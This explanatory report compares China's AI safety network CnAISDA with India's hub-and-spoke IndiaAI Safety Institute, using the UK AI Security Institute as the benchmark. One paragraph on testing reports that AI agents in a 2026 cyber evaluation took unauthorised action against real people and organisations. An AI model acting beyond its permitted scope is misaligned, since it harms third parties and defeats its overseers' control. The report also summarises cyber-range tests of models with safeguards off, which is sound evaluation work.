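# China's and India's national AI safety bodies as networks: who tests models, who speaks abroad and who is answerable

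## What does a national AI safety body do, and what changes when it is a network?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, measures and helps reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Britain and the United States founded the first ones in 2023, the year of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's work on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

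Both governments built new organisations for the purpose, but several countries that followed joined existing institutions under a common mandate instead. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think tank, lists Canada, France and India as having done this. China took the same course in February 2025 with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose members include universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. India had announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute a month earlier.

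### The work of an institute

The best-known job of a national AI safety body is evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI model can do, what it will do, and what a determined user can push it to do. The simplest form is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In more demanding evaluations, testers give the model tools and a goal and record how far it gets. The British and American institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and on severe harms such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Singer and colleagues note that other institutes give more weight to privacy violations, bias or harmful content.

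Testing continues after a company releases a model. This matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. In the summer of 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The two performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

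Institutes also research how to make models safer, as well as how to measure them. The UK institute, for example, studies whether filtering dangerous material out of a biological model's training data keeps the model harmless after someone trains it further. The filter worked, but its effect may not last. The institute also runs a fund with partners to support outside research on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 the fund had made its first 60 awards, with £27 million committed in total.

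A national AI safety body uses its tests and research to develop standards and guidance. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that other testers can use the same methods. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it believes frontier developers most urgently need.

The original reason for having such a body was to advise government. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that governments can regulate AI well only if they understand it better than they do now. More recently, the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister at the end of November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more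 powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The remaining job is working with foreign counterparts. In 2026 the UK institute and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That year the UK institute also signed an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings. It also met its peers in Seoul as part of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of national institutes formed in November 2024 under an earlier name.

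This list does not include regulation. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British institute's advisory role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, a collection of parliamentary records, reproduces the exchange. The institute's work with the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary on both sides.

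### What testing a model requires

The test that the UK institute published on 1 December 2026 gives a good idea of what testing requires in practice. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack practice. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

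The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. Its builders hardened it and planted no way in, so a model had to find a weakness they did not know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 completed runs of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

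Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence about the models' underlying skill but weak evidence about what a member of the public could do with the released product against a company that is defending its network. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative, because the institute evaluated all three models with their safeguards disabled.

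To learn this, the institute needed a version of the model without its safeguards. Ordinary customers get the model with its safeguards on, and a test of that product measures the safeguards as much as the model. For a closed model, only the developer can supply a version without safeguards, so the tester depends on the developer's trust, as in Britain, or on a legal power to demand access. A tester who sees a model before release can also influence the decision to release it.

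Staff were probably the scarcest resource. Faisal reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy, working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence authority. The $50 cost of a run is trivial by comparison. Computing power still matters, because testers of open-weight models have to run the models themselves and let them work for a long time. The institute has found that raising the cap on computing changes how capable a model appears, so a body limited to short runs may call a dangerous model safe. In its April tests, the institute allowed some models up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write) per attempt.

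A body that tests AI models needs secure facilities, a requirement outsiders easily overlook. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI stresses that no model broke out of its enclosure, and that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards, as was common practice. Other bodies using the same set-up could therefore face the same risk. AISI has since changed the security of its tests and says that work remains.

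Finally, someone must have the authority to decide what to publish and whom to warn. Publishing an account of an attack can help attackers, but withholding it leaves defenders unprepared. For Zero Energy, the institute published a summary and a technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and stated in both that the safeguards had been off. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). After the accident with the agents, the institute warned GitHub, the software platform that the agents had reached, before it published anything.

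This work costs little compared with the budgets of the companies under test. In mid-2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It also had priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October the government promised the institute a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). How much this raises the annual budget depends on how many years the institute takes to spend it.

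### Single agencies and networks

Britain's safety institute is a single agency inside one government department, with its own staff, budget and head. This was easy to see in July 2026, when Burnham broke up the science and technology department to which the institute belonged. One sentence in the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), transferred responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

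A network body has no such single owner. It consists of existing organisations that keep their own staff and budgets but share a name or a mandate. In the hub-and-spoke form, which India chose, a central office (the hub) assigns work to partner institutions (the spokes). In other networks, no hub can assign work, and members coordinate as equals. Either kind may have a secretariat, whose permanent staff handle daily business such as arranging meetings and answering letters. A secretariat can keep a network running between conferences, but it does not by itself provide the technical staff to build a cyber range.

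A network like this would face difficulties at every stage of the Zero Energy test. A developer willing to hand over an unprotected model would need to know which member will hold it and who will be liable if it leaks. The specialists who would spend five months on the range work for a university or laboratory, which has its own plans and must agree to release them. If an agent attacks a real company during the test, the member that ran it, the hub and the supervising ministry could each expect another to act. Written agreements can settle all of these points in advance, whereas a single agency settles most of them through its ordinary chain of command.

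A network also has advantages. It starts with people and laboratories that already exist, whereas Britain had to recruit, and it can draw on fields that no single office would cover. Some of its members may be experienced testers, so a country can have the ability to test models even if its national safety body does not. Singer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that CnAISDA itself did not test models, but several of its members had done substantial work on safety evaluations.

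The two forms overlap. A hub with a large staff and control of the money would behave much like a single agency with contractors, and a government department can neglect an agency until it exists in little more than name. Who employs, pays and can instruct the testers matters more than whether the body is called an agency or a network.

### What would count as success

A network can do the work of a national safety institute if it can test AI models and speak for its country abroad, and if its leaders answer for what it does. Britain's institute is a rough standard for each of these. A network can meet that standard without copying the British institute's form or having powers that institute lacks, such as the right to compel a developer to hand over a model.

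A network counts as testing models if it, or a member working on its assignment, repeatedly evaluates frontier models for serious risks, has the access each test requires, and reports the results in the network's name. A test that a member runs for its own purposes shows that the country has testers, but it is not the network's work. A new benchmark does not count either until somebody applies it to current models and reports the scores. Some secrecy about results is reasonable, but if a government withholds them, outsiders have no evidence that the network meets this standard, and the fair verdict is "unknown".

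A network can speak for its country abroad only if foreign governments or institutes treat it as the country's counterpart and its representatives can make promises that their own government then keeps, such as to run a joint test or share findings. Britain's agreement with Australia and its joint assessment with CAISI meet that standard. A well-connected professor can usefully explain national policy at a conference, but other governments cannot hold the country to what the professor says.

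Leadership is answerable when a named person directs the network's work, has enough control over its staff or money to change that work, and must explain it to an identifiable superior who can replace that person. In Britain, outsiders can see the whole chain. The directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. The next day the prime minister appeared before a parliamentary committee and set out his position on AI in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). The superior can be a ministry rather than a parliament, provided that outsiders can tell which ministry it is and that it can order a change. Even an eminent chair would not meet this standard if they presided over meetings of a dozen institutions but could not instruct any of them to run a test.

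## How was China's network formed, and who belongs to it?

A small group of Chinese scientists and policy scholars had worried about catastrophic AI risks for years before China had an institution devoted to them. Singer and colleagues trace these concerns to the late 2010s. The concerns reached official policy in 2021, when the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. But regulators had more immediate priorities, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023) dealt mainly with what people see online. The safety assessments required by the 2023 rules mostly cover politically sensitive content.

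### From Bletchley Park to Paris

In 2023, Chinese experts began signing joint warnings with foreign colleagues. In May, leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, several prominent scientists joined Western counterparts in an open letter calling for coordinated work on AI safety.

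Britain then invited China to the Bletchley summit in November, over considerable opposition. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), a report from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, recounts that a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to the summit. China signed the summit's declaration, promising to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Britain and the United States announced institutes at the summit, but China had no equivalent, and this began to matter over the following year.

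Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' voluntary safety commitments there. But China was not among the governments that pledged to link their safety institutes. It was also not among the ten founding members of the International Network when the group first met, in San Francisco that November, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina reports three explanations that observers offered in private for China's absence. Bureaucratic friction may have slowed China down, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Nobody has settled the matter in public, but the lack of an institute was probably at least part of the reason.

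By then people had been openly discussing the idea of a Chinese institute for some months. In June 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory, included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and foreign speakers in its annual conference. Remarks by Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prompted several Chinese panellists to say they would welcome a national institute. In the same month Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced what he called the "Chinese AI Safety Network".

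In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee also called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". It did so at its Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set the country's domestic goals. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, notes that the official English text used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had "security". The decision placed the goal next to public dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks but did not specify which AI risks the party had in mind. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, also called for research on "frontier safety technology".

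The plenum's text did not promise a national institute, though some observers took it as a sign that one was coming. The network that followed, CnAISDA, does not oversee anybody. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, describes it as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system. The plenum probably helped the network's founders mainly by making AI safety a respectable cause.

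### Rival bids

Several groups seem to have wanted the national role. Shanghai's city government set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024, and Beijing's did the same in September. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe rumours and debate about the institute's form, leadership and participants. They infer that some of the new bodies were attempts to become the national institute, though none of the founders has confirmed this publicly.

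In January 2025 Concordia AI reported no news of the Shanghai municipal laboratory's activities since its launch. The other municipal body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), headed by Zeng Yi, appears to run safety tests on Chinese models and does for the city roughly what a national institute does for a country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on planned American-Chinese talks about AI safety, dates the institute's founding to February 2025, but Concordia AI's January review already includes a Beijing body, so the earlier date looks right.

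Zeng also came closest to predicting the eventual network. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The name is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted. The Internet Archive first captured a site under the same Chinese name that month, but the site named no people or organisations, so its connection with Zeng or with the network launched in Paris is unclear. In late October and early November, AI policy experts in Beijing were still noting that China had not announced its national body, so Zeng's slide looks like a proposal or an early plan.

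*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 paper by Elmgren and Guest for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used public sources to identify five promising Chinese counterparts for foreign AI safety institutes. Four of them joined the network four months later: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a think tank under the industry ministry, and an institute at Tsinghua University. The fifth, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, did not join.

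China's network launched on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. About ten jurisdictions had institutes by then, and several of these were also networks, so a Chinese one no longer looked unusual. A few days before the summit, the official list of side events described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, chaired the launch and introduced the network in the same terms. He presented it as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China had published shortly before the Bletchley summit.

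### A name that changes in translation

The network's Chinese name, Zhongguo Rengong Zhineng Fazhan yu Anquan Yanjiu Wangluo, literally means "China Artificial Intelligence Development and Safety Research Network". Its English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety before development, omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders adapted the order to the audience, putting safety first for foreign counterparts and development, the government's main economic goal, first at home. They also think that "association" may have been a way to avoid confusion with the International Network, whose name was then very similar. Both explanations are plausible, but the people involved did not use the English name consistently. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called the body a "Network" in the article that announced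 it to English-language readers. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, an organiser of the launch, put development first in the headline of its account, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), but safety first in the closing paragraph. The English name therefore looks more like an unsettled translation than a careful message.

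The network's name is also ambiguous because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The word appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and Xi Jinping has made the balance between development and *anquan* one of his main themes. A Chinese official who hears the network's name may think of political stability and data protection as readily as of runaway AI. DigiChina points out that one of the network's members published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the international AI safety community took shape. The name therefore allows a much wider agenda than frontier risk, even though the founders spoke in Paris about catastrophic dangers.

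### The eight founding members

The network has eight founding members. Some belong to ministries and all are under state supervision, but they do not share a direct superior. Concordia AI's early 2025 newsletter, *AI Safety in China #19*, groups them into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks.

Tsinghua University and Peking University, both in Beijing, are China's two most prestigious universities and come under the Ministry of Education. Tsinghua, the stronger in science and engineering, is the centre of the network. Its participating units include the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), a policy research institute that helped organise the launch, and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which trains some of the country's best computer scientists. Tsinghua began with strong American influence and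 has kept wide contacts abroad, which suits a network meant largely for dealing with foreigners. Its president, like the heads of most Chinese universities, is a party official, and the university's research priorities stay close to national ones. Peking University has been much less visible in the network.

The third academic member is the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA). The academy is the country's main state research organisation and reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Tsinghua account of the launch lists the whole academy as a member, but the network's website and later descriptions list only the institute. The narrower listing is probably more accurate, and it implies a considerably smaller commitment from the academy.

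Three members are government-backed laboratories. One of them, BAAI, develops advanced AI and hosts a conference where Chinese and foreign researchers regularly meet. It has also been closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China and the West issue joint warnings. In March 2025, a month after the network's launch, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but American researchers may hesitate to discuss technical matters with BAAI because it is hard to tell when discussion becomes technology transfer.

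The other large laboratory, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, exists mainly to support China's AI industry and produce technical advances. Safety is not its stated focus, but it has published some of the best-known Chinese safety benchmarks. The third, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, is less well known abroad. It is led by Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, and organised the Paris launch together with I-AIIG. This gives Tsinghua's circle more influence in the network than one would expect from one member in eight.

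The two remaining members belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) was an obvious choice because it tests AI models, has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, and has perhaps the largest public output on AI governance of any think tank of its kind. In December 2024 the alliance persuaded 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, to endorse a list of safety commitments. CAICT later asked the signatories to report on what they had done.

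The inclusion of the ministry's other body, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), is harder to explain. CCID provides research and technical services to the government and coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It also provides testing services to the military industry and helps it turn joint civilian and military innovations into products. CCID had taken part in some unofficial international talks on the digital economy, but Singer and colleagues consider it a minor player in international AI policy, with little connection to AI specifically.

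They offer two possible reasons for CCID's membership. CCID may be there to arrange things and keep CnAISDA's members in touch, as it does for industry associations. Or it may represent industrial development, as a balance to members who worry more about risk. If the first reason is right, CCID should handle at least some of the network's administration, but there is no public sign of this, and the contact address and phone number belong to Tsinghua. The second reason fits the network's name better, since the network claims to be about development as well as safety. CCID's membership also gives the industry ministry a second seat. Neither the network nor CCID has explained the choice, and both reasons could be true.

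The municipal institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are not members, although they were the closest things China had to AI safety institutes in 2024. No body under the Cyberspace Administration of China belongs either. The Administration, which regulates the internet, decides whether a chatbot may open to the public and can test the model beforehand. The founders brought together several institutions with overlapping claims without having to choose among them, but did not bring in the agency with the strongest legal hold over Chinese developers.

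### The people

The website that went online before the launch listed ten experts but no director, and did not describe the experts' roles. Most of those who have spoken for the network are senior academics who have long dealt with both the Chinese government and foreign colleagues.

Andrew Yao gives the network its scientific standing. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Xi wrote him a public letter of praise in 2024. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its newer College of AI, and is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. He warns about AI as starkly in China as he does abroad. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI amounted to a new species far more powerful than humans, and that people would be eliminated if they did nothing.

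Xue Lan, who chaired the launch, is the network's main link to domestic policy. He is the dean of I-AIIG, advises the State Council and chaired the expert committee that produced the 2021 ethical norms. He, Yao and others wrote a 2024 article in *Science* warning that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. He is also the dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua that draws about 80 per cent of its students from outside China.

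Fu Ying has been the network's most prominent public voice, although her formal position is uncertain. She was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry and now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running talks on AI with American think tanks. She announced the network at another event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*. Singer and colleagues did not find her name on the network's website in 2025, but AI Frontiers counts her among its leaders and calls her the primary public spokesperson.

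Zeng Yi belongs to the network through CASIA, where he studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics and safety. He briefed the UN Security Council on AI in 2023 and served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The network's founders listed him as an expert but did not admit his Beijing institute. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-organised forum, he was still the institute's dean in March 2026, when he chaired a symposium on the safety risks of frontier AI that it had helped to organise. He promotes AI safety abroad under at least two affiliations, which may confuse foreign partners about which one represents China.

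Two others, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, come from members that do practical testing. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and has argued that AI capabilities and safety should advance together. Wei Kai works at CAICT, as does Wei Liang, a vice president there who spoke at the launch. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026 Zhou became chair of a TC260 working group on AI safety standards and Wei Kai became one of its four vice chairs. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. These roles may do more to shape what Chinese companies have to do than the two men's work for the network, but the roles belong to the standards committee, and the network has no authority over its work.

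Xu Wei, Yao's deputy at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, is the last of the seven leaders AI Frontiers names. Four of the seven (Yao, Xue, Fu and Xu) work at Tsinghua, and none work at Peking University or CCID.

### What exists behind the name

At its launch, CnAISDA had very little apart from its members. DigiChina's researchers found an English-only website with many broken links and Tsinghua as the main contact, and could not tell whether the network would have a secretariat. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several of the summit's side events, called CnAISDA a loose network "without a secretariat or executive body". Its author suspected that this form reflected a lack of unified leadership on AI safety among Chinese research institutions, and perhaps a government that was still undecided.

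Four months later Singer and colleagues had interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language reports and party documents, and found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. The network's address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and they thought some of the university's senior figures might form part of a secretariat if the members ever created one. The three repeated the main points in October 2025 and added that the network still lacked a Chinese-language website. That makes some sense for a body that speaks mostly to foreigners. It also suggests that the founders were not trying very hard to attract attention at home, although Chinese state media covered the launch extensively.

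Singer and colleagues also argue that the network can be useful without new capacity, because foreign institutes now have a clear point of contact. This is fair if someone at Tsinghua responds to enquiries and can bring in the right member. A point of contact needs far less money than a testing laboratory, and a university that already runs conferences and exchange programmes can probably absorb the cost. But the arrangement leaves the network dependent on Tsinghua's goodwill and on a handful of busy professors, several of whom run other organisations.

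Evidence from 2026 is thinner. The network's website was still up on 1 April, when researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, consulted its "About Us" page for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In June the Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network of existing institutions that tested no models itself. Its analysis cites the 2025 Carnegie paper for that point, so it does not independently confirm that nothing had changed.

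The best recent evidence comes from a source close to the network. On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised an evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists the same eight institutions as the network's initiators but mentions no secretariat, director or budget. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units, and the account of the evening appeared on a Tsinghua website. The university therefore still seems to supply the people and practical help, as it did under the arrangement of February 2025.

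However, that account is an event notice that lists the founders, and it would read much the same if other members had joined since. It also might not mention a small permanent office. As of July 2026, the network was active, its founders were the same, and it had no publicly visible staff of its own. Whether it gained a secretariat, new members or a Chinese-language website between then and December 2026 is unclear.

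## How is India's hub-and-spoke institute meant to work, and how much of it exists?

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, before it had any members. China's network launched in Paris less than two weeks later with eight. Under the plan in IndiaAI's announcement, *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute, and universities, research bodies and private companies would then join its hub and take up projects. The announcement also included larger items, among them access to more than 18,000 graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models.

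The idea was already several months old. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), written for the think tank Carnegie India, had outlined an Indian institute, drawing on talks with people in industry, government and civil society. The government had held its own consultation by December 2024.

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, in March 2024. IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, runs the Mission. The Corporation is a company under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The Mission has seven pillars, including computing capacity, datasets, skills and finance for start-ups. The safety institute comes under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which has by far the smallest budget.

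The safety pillar receives ₹20.46 crore over five years (a crore is ten million), about 0.2 per cent of the Mission's ₹10,371.92 crore. MeitY gave these figures to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology for its report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). Computing capacity receives ₹4,563.36 crore, and overheads and contingencies receive five times as much as the safety pillar. The pillar's five-year budget is worth less than £2 million, whereas the UK institute reported £66 million for one year.

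The comparison is a little unfair, because the Mission's planners did not design the pillar to support an institute. MeitY told the committee the pillar was for research projects, tools, guidelines and checklists that innovators could use to assess themselves. It is unclear whether the ministry has since set aside money for the institute.

### The mandate and the question of powers

The fullest official account of the institute is the call for partners that IndiaAI published on 9 May 2025. It sets out a mandate in four parts:

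- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines, protocols and best practices suited to India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing the country for the next generation of AI systems

The official descriptions all emphasise India. The January announcement promised research using Indian datasets that would take account of the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity, and the call added that the institute's methods should be relevant to the developing world. One obvious task would be to check whether a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Tamil or Marathi. Foreign developers and institutes have less reason to do that work thoroughly, so an Indian institute could contribute something new even with a modest budget.

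However, the mandate did not mention testing companies' models or dealing with foreign counterparts, both of which the British institute does. It did cover benchmarks and measurement systems, which testers need. In November 2025 the government published the India AI Governance Guidelines, a national framework drafted by a MeitY committee. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's Press Information Bureau, shows that the committee wanted the institute to develop draft standards and testing methods, work with international bodies and give technical guidance to regulators and industry. By July 2026 the official description included testing AI systems and evaluating emerging risks, according to *IndiaAI Mission Strengthens AI Driven Governance through Collaboration and Innovation*, a press release copied on the government information portal Vikaspedia. On paper,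 the institute's job now looks much more like the British one.

The call for partners also gave the institute the much bigger responsibility of ensuring that AI in India is safe and trustworthy and protecting citizens "from any harm from the use of AI". The institute cannot do this by writing guidelines and supporting research. It would need powers to inspect companies and order changes, and its mandate includes neither.

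In December 2024, before the launch, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator. He also asked whether it had settled a procedure for choosing the institute's members. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

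Prasada answered the question's four parts together and did not settle either point. Most of the reply covers India's international AI rankings and progress on each pillar of the Mission, and an annex lists 27 places due to receive data laboratories. Only the last paragraph deals with the institute. In it, Prasada said that the government had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies about the institute's framework, scope and way of working, and that the institute would be a key pillar of AI governance. O'Brien's question was "unstarred", which means it received only a written answer and nobody could press Prasada on it in the chamber.

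Later texts largely answer O'Brien's first point. A body that gives technical guidance to regulators is an adviser, and the official descriptions from 2025 and 2026 mention no power to compel a company. On the second, the government chose an open call for applications.

### From application to cell

An institution that wants to become a spoke answers the call for partners through an online form, listing the areas in which it could help. It must show that it has AI expertise and suitable infrastructure, and that it faces no legal or regulatory bar. Each organisation may submit only one proposal. IndiaAI encouraged joint applications, provided the applicants made clear who would do what.

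The hub then selects partners and divides the work among them based on their expertise and the help they offered in their applications. IndiaAI expected each partner's scope of work to be "dynamic", so the hub could change assignments as the technology changed. In an ordinary research grant, by contrast, researchers propose a project and then carry it out.

Once a partner has an assignment, it sets up a dedicated unit called an IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell. IndiaAI described the cells as "decentralised capacity" that would carry out the technical work the institute assigned to them. A computer science department's cell might use the department's own researchers and servers to build a test for harmful advice in Hindi, then send the results to the hub.

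The money takes the form of a grant-in-aid, a sum the government gives an organisation for an agreed purpose on agreed conditions. Recipients normally have to account for their spending, and a government can withhold later instalments if the work is not delivered. This would give India's hub some control, though less than an employer has. China's network seems to lack such control, since there is no sign that any of CnAISDA's members can pay or instruct another.

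The hub also needs staff who can turn a goal as broad as preparing for next-generation AI into an assignment that a laboratory can carry out, and then judge the result, even though its partners do the research. Without such staff, the partners will probably do the research they already wanted to do and put the institute's name on it.

IndiaAI's call for applications was open to public and private universities, research institutes, autonomous public bodies, government agencies, companies, trusts and start-ups. China's founding members, by contrast, are all under state supervision. Admitting companies gives India access to engineers who work with current models, many of whom are not in universities. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, because a company that sells AI systems could help write the benchmarks for them. Avoiding this would depend on the hub assigning work carefully.

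IndiaAI first set a deadline of 9 June 2025, one month after it published the call, and later extended it to 9 July. The notice gave no reason. IndiaAI may have received too few applications, or universities may have needed longer to get internal approval, so the extension is weak evidence about the level of interest.

### Partners and projects

IndiaAI does not appear to have named any partners in the almost seventeen months since the deadline, and there is no sign that a cell has opened. It may have chosen partners privately.

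The government's own progress reports also suggest that there is nothing to announce. On 29 July 2026 Prasada gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house, a written account of what the IndiaAI Mission had done. *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says the account listed 686 fellowships across 178 institutions and broke down the 162 that went to students from the state of Tamil Nadu by level of study. The safety institute received one sentence, which gave no number of partners or cells. Since the rest of the account was so detailed, Prasada would probably have given the number of cells if there were any.

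The Mission's thirteen research projects, on subjects ranging from bias in medical AI to deepfake detection, are not the institute's spokes, and none of them came from the call for partners. IndiaAI had chosen the first eight by December 2024, before Vaishnaw announced the institute. It opened a second call for projects on 10 December 2024, and the Press Information Bureau (2025) reported in October 2025 that the other five had been selected from more than 400 proposals.

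It makes more sense to count the thirteen as projects that the Mission funds than to count the organisations running them as spokes. Those organisations could qualify under the January 2025 announcement, which loosely described partners as institutions that would join the hub and take up projects under the pillar. But the May call required a partner to set up a standing unit in the institute's name and accept work that the hub assigned and could change. A team with a grant for one project has not agreed to any of that.

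The 400 proposals also show that Indian institutions were willing to apply for safety money, so unwillingness is a less likely reason for the missing partners, although a standing cell is a greater commitment than a single project. A shortage of money may be a better explanation. If the thirteen projects shared the pillar's whole five-year allocation equally, each would receive just under ₹1.6 crore and nothing would remain for cells. The actual grants may be smaller, and the ministry can add funds, but the original budget leaves little room for a second set of recipients. The committee behind the Guidelines also called for "adequate resources" for the institute, which suggests that its members thought the money was short.

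A simpler possible obstacle is that a partner needs somebody to sign an agreement with, and it is doubtful whether the institute was ready to sign one.

### Established, or still to be constituted?

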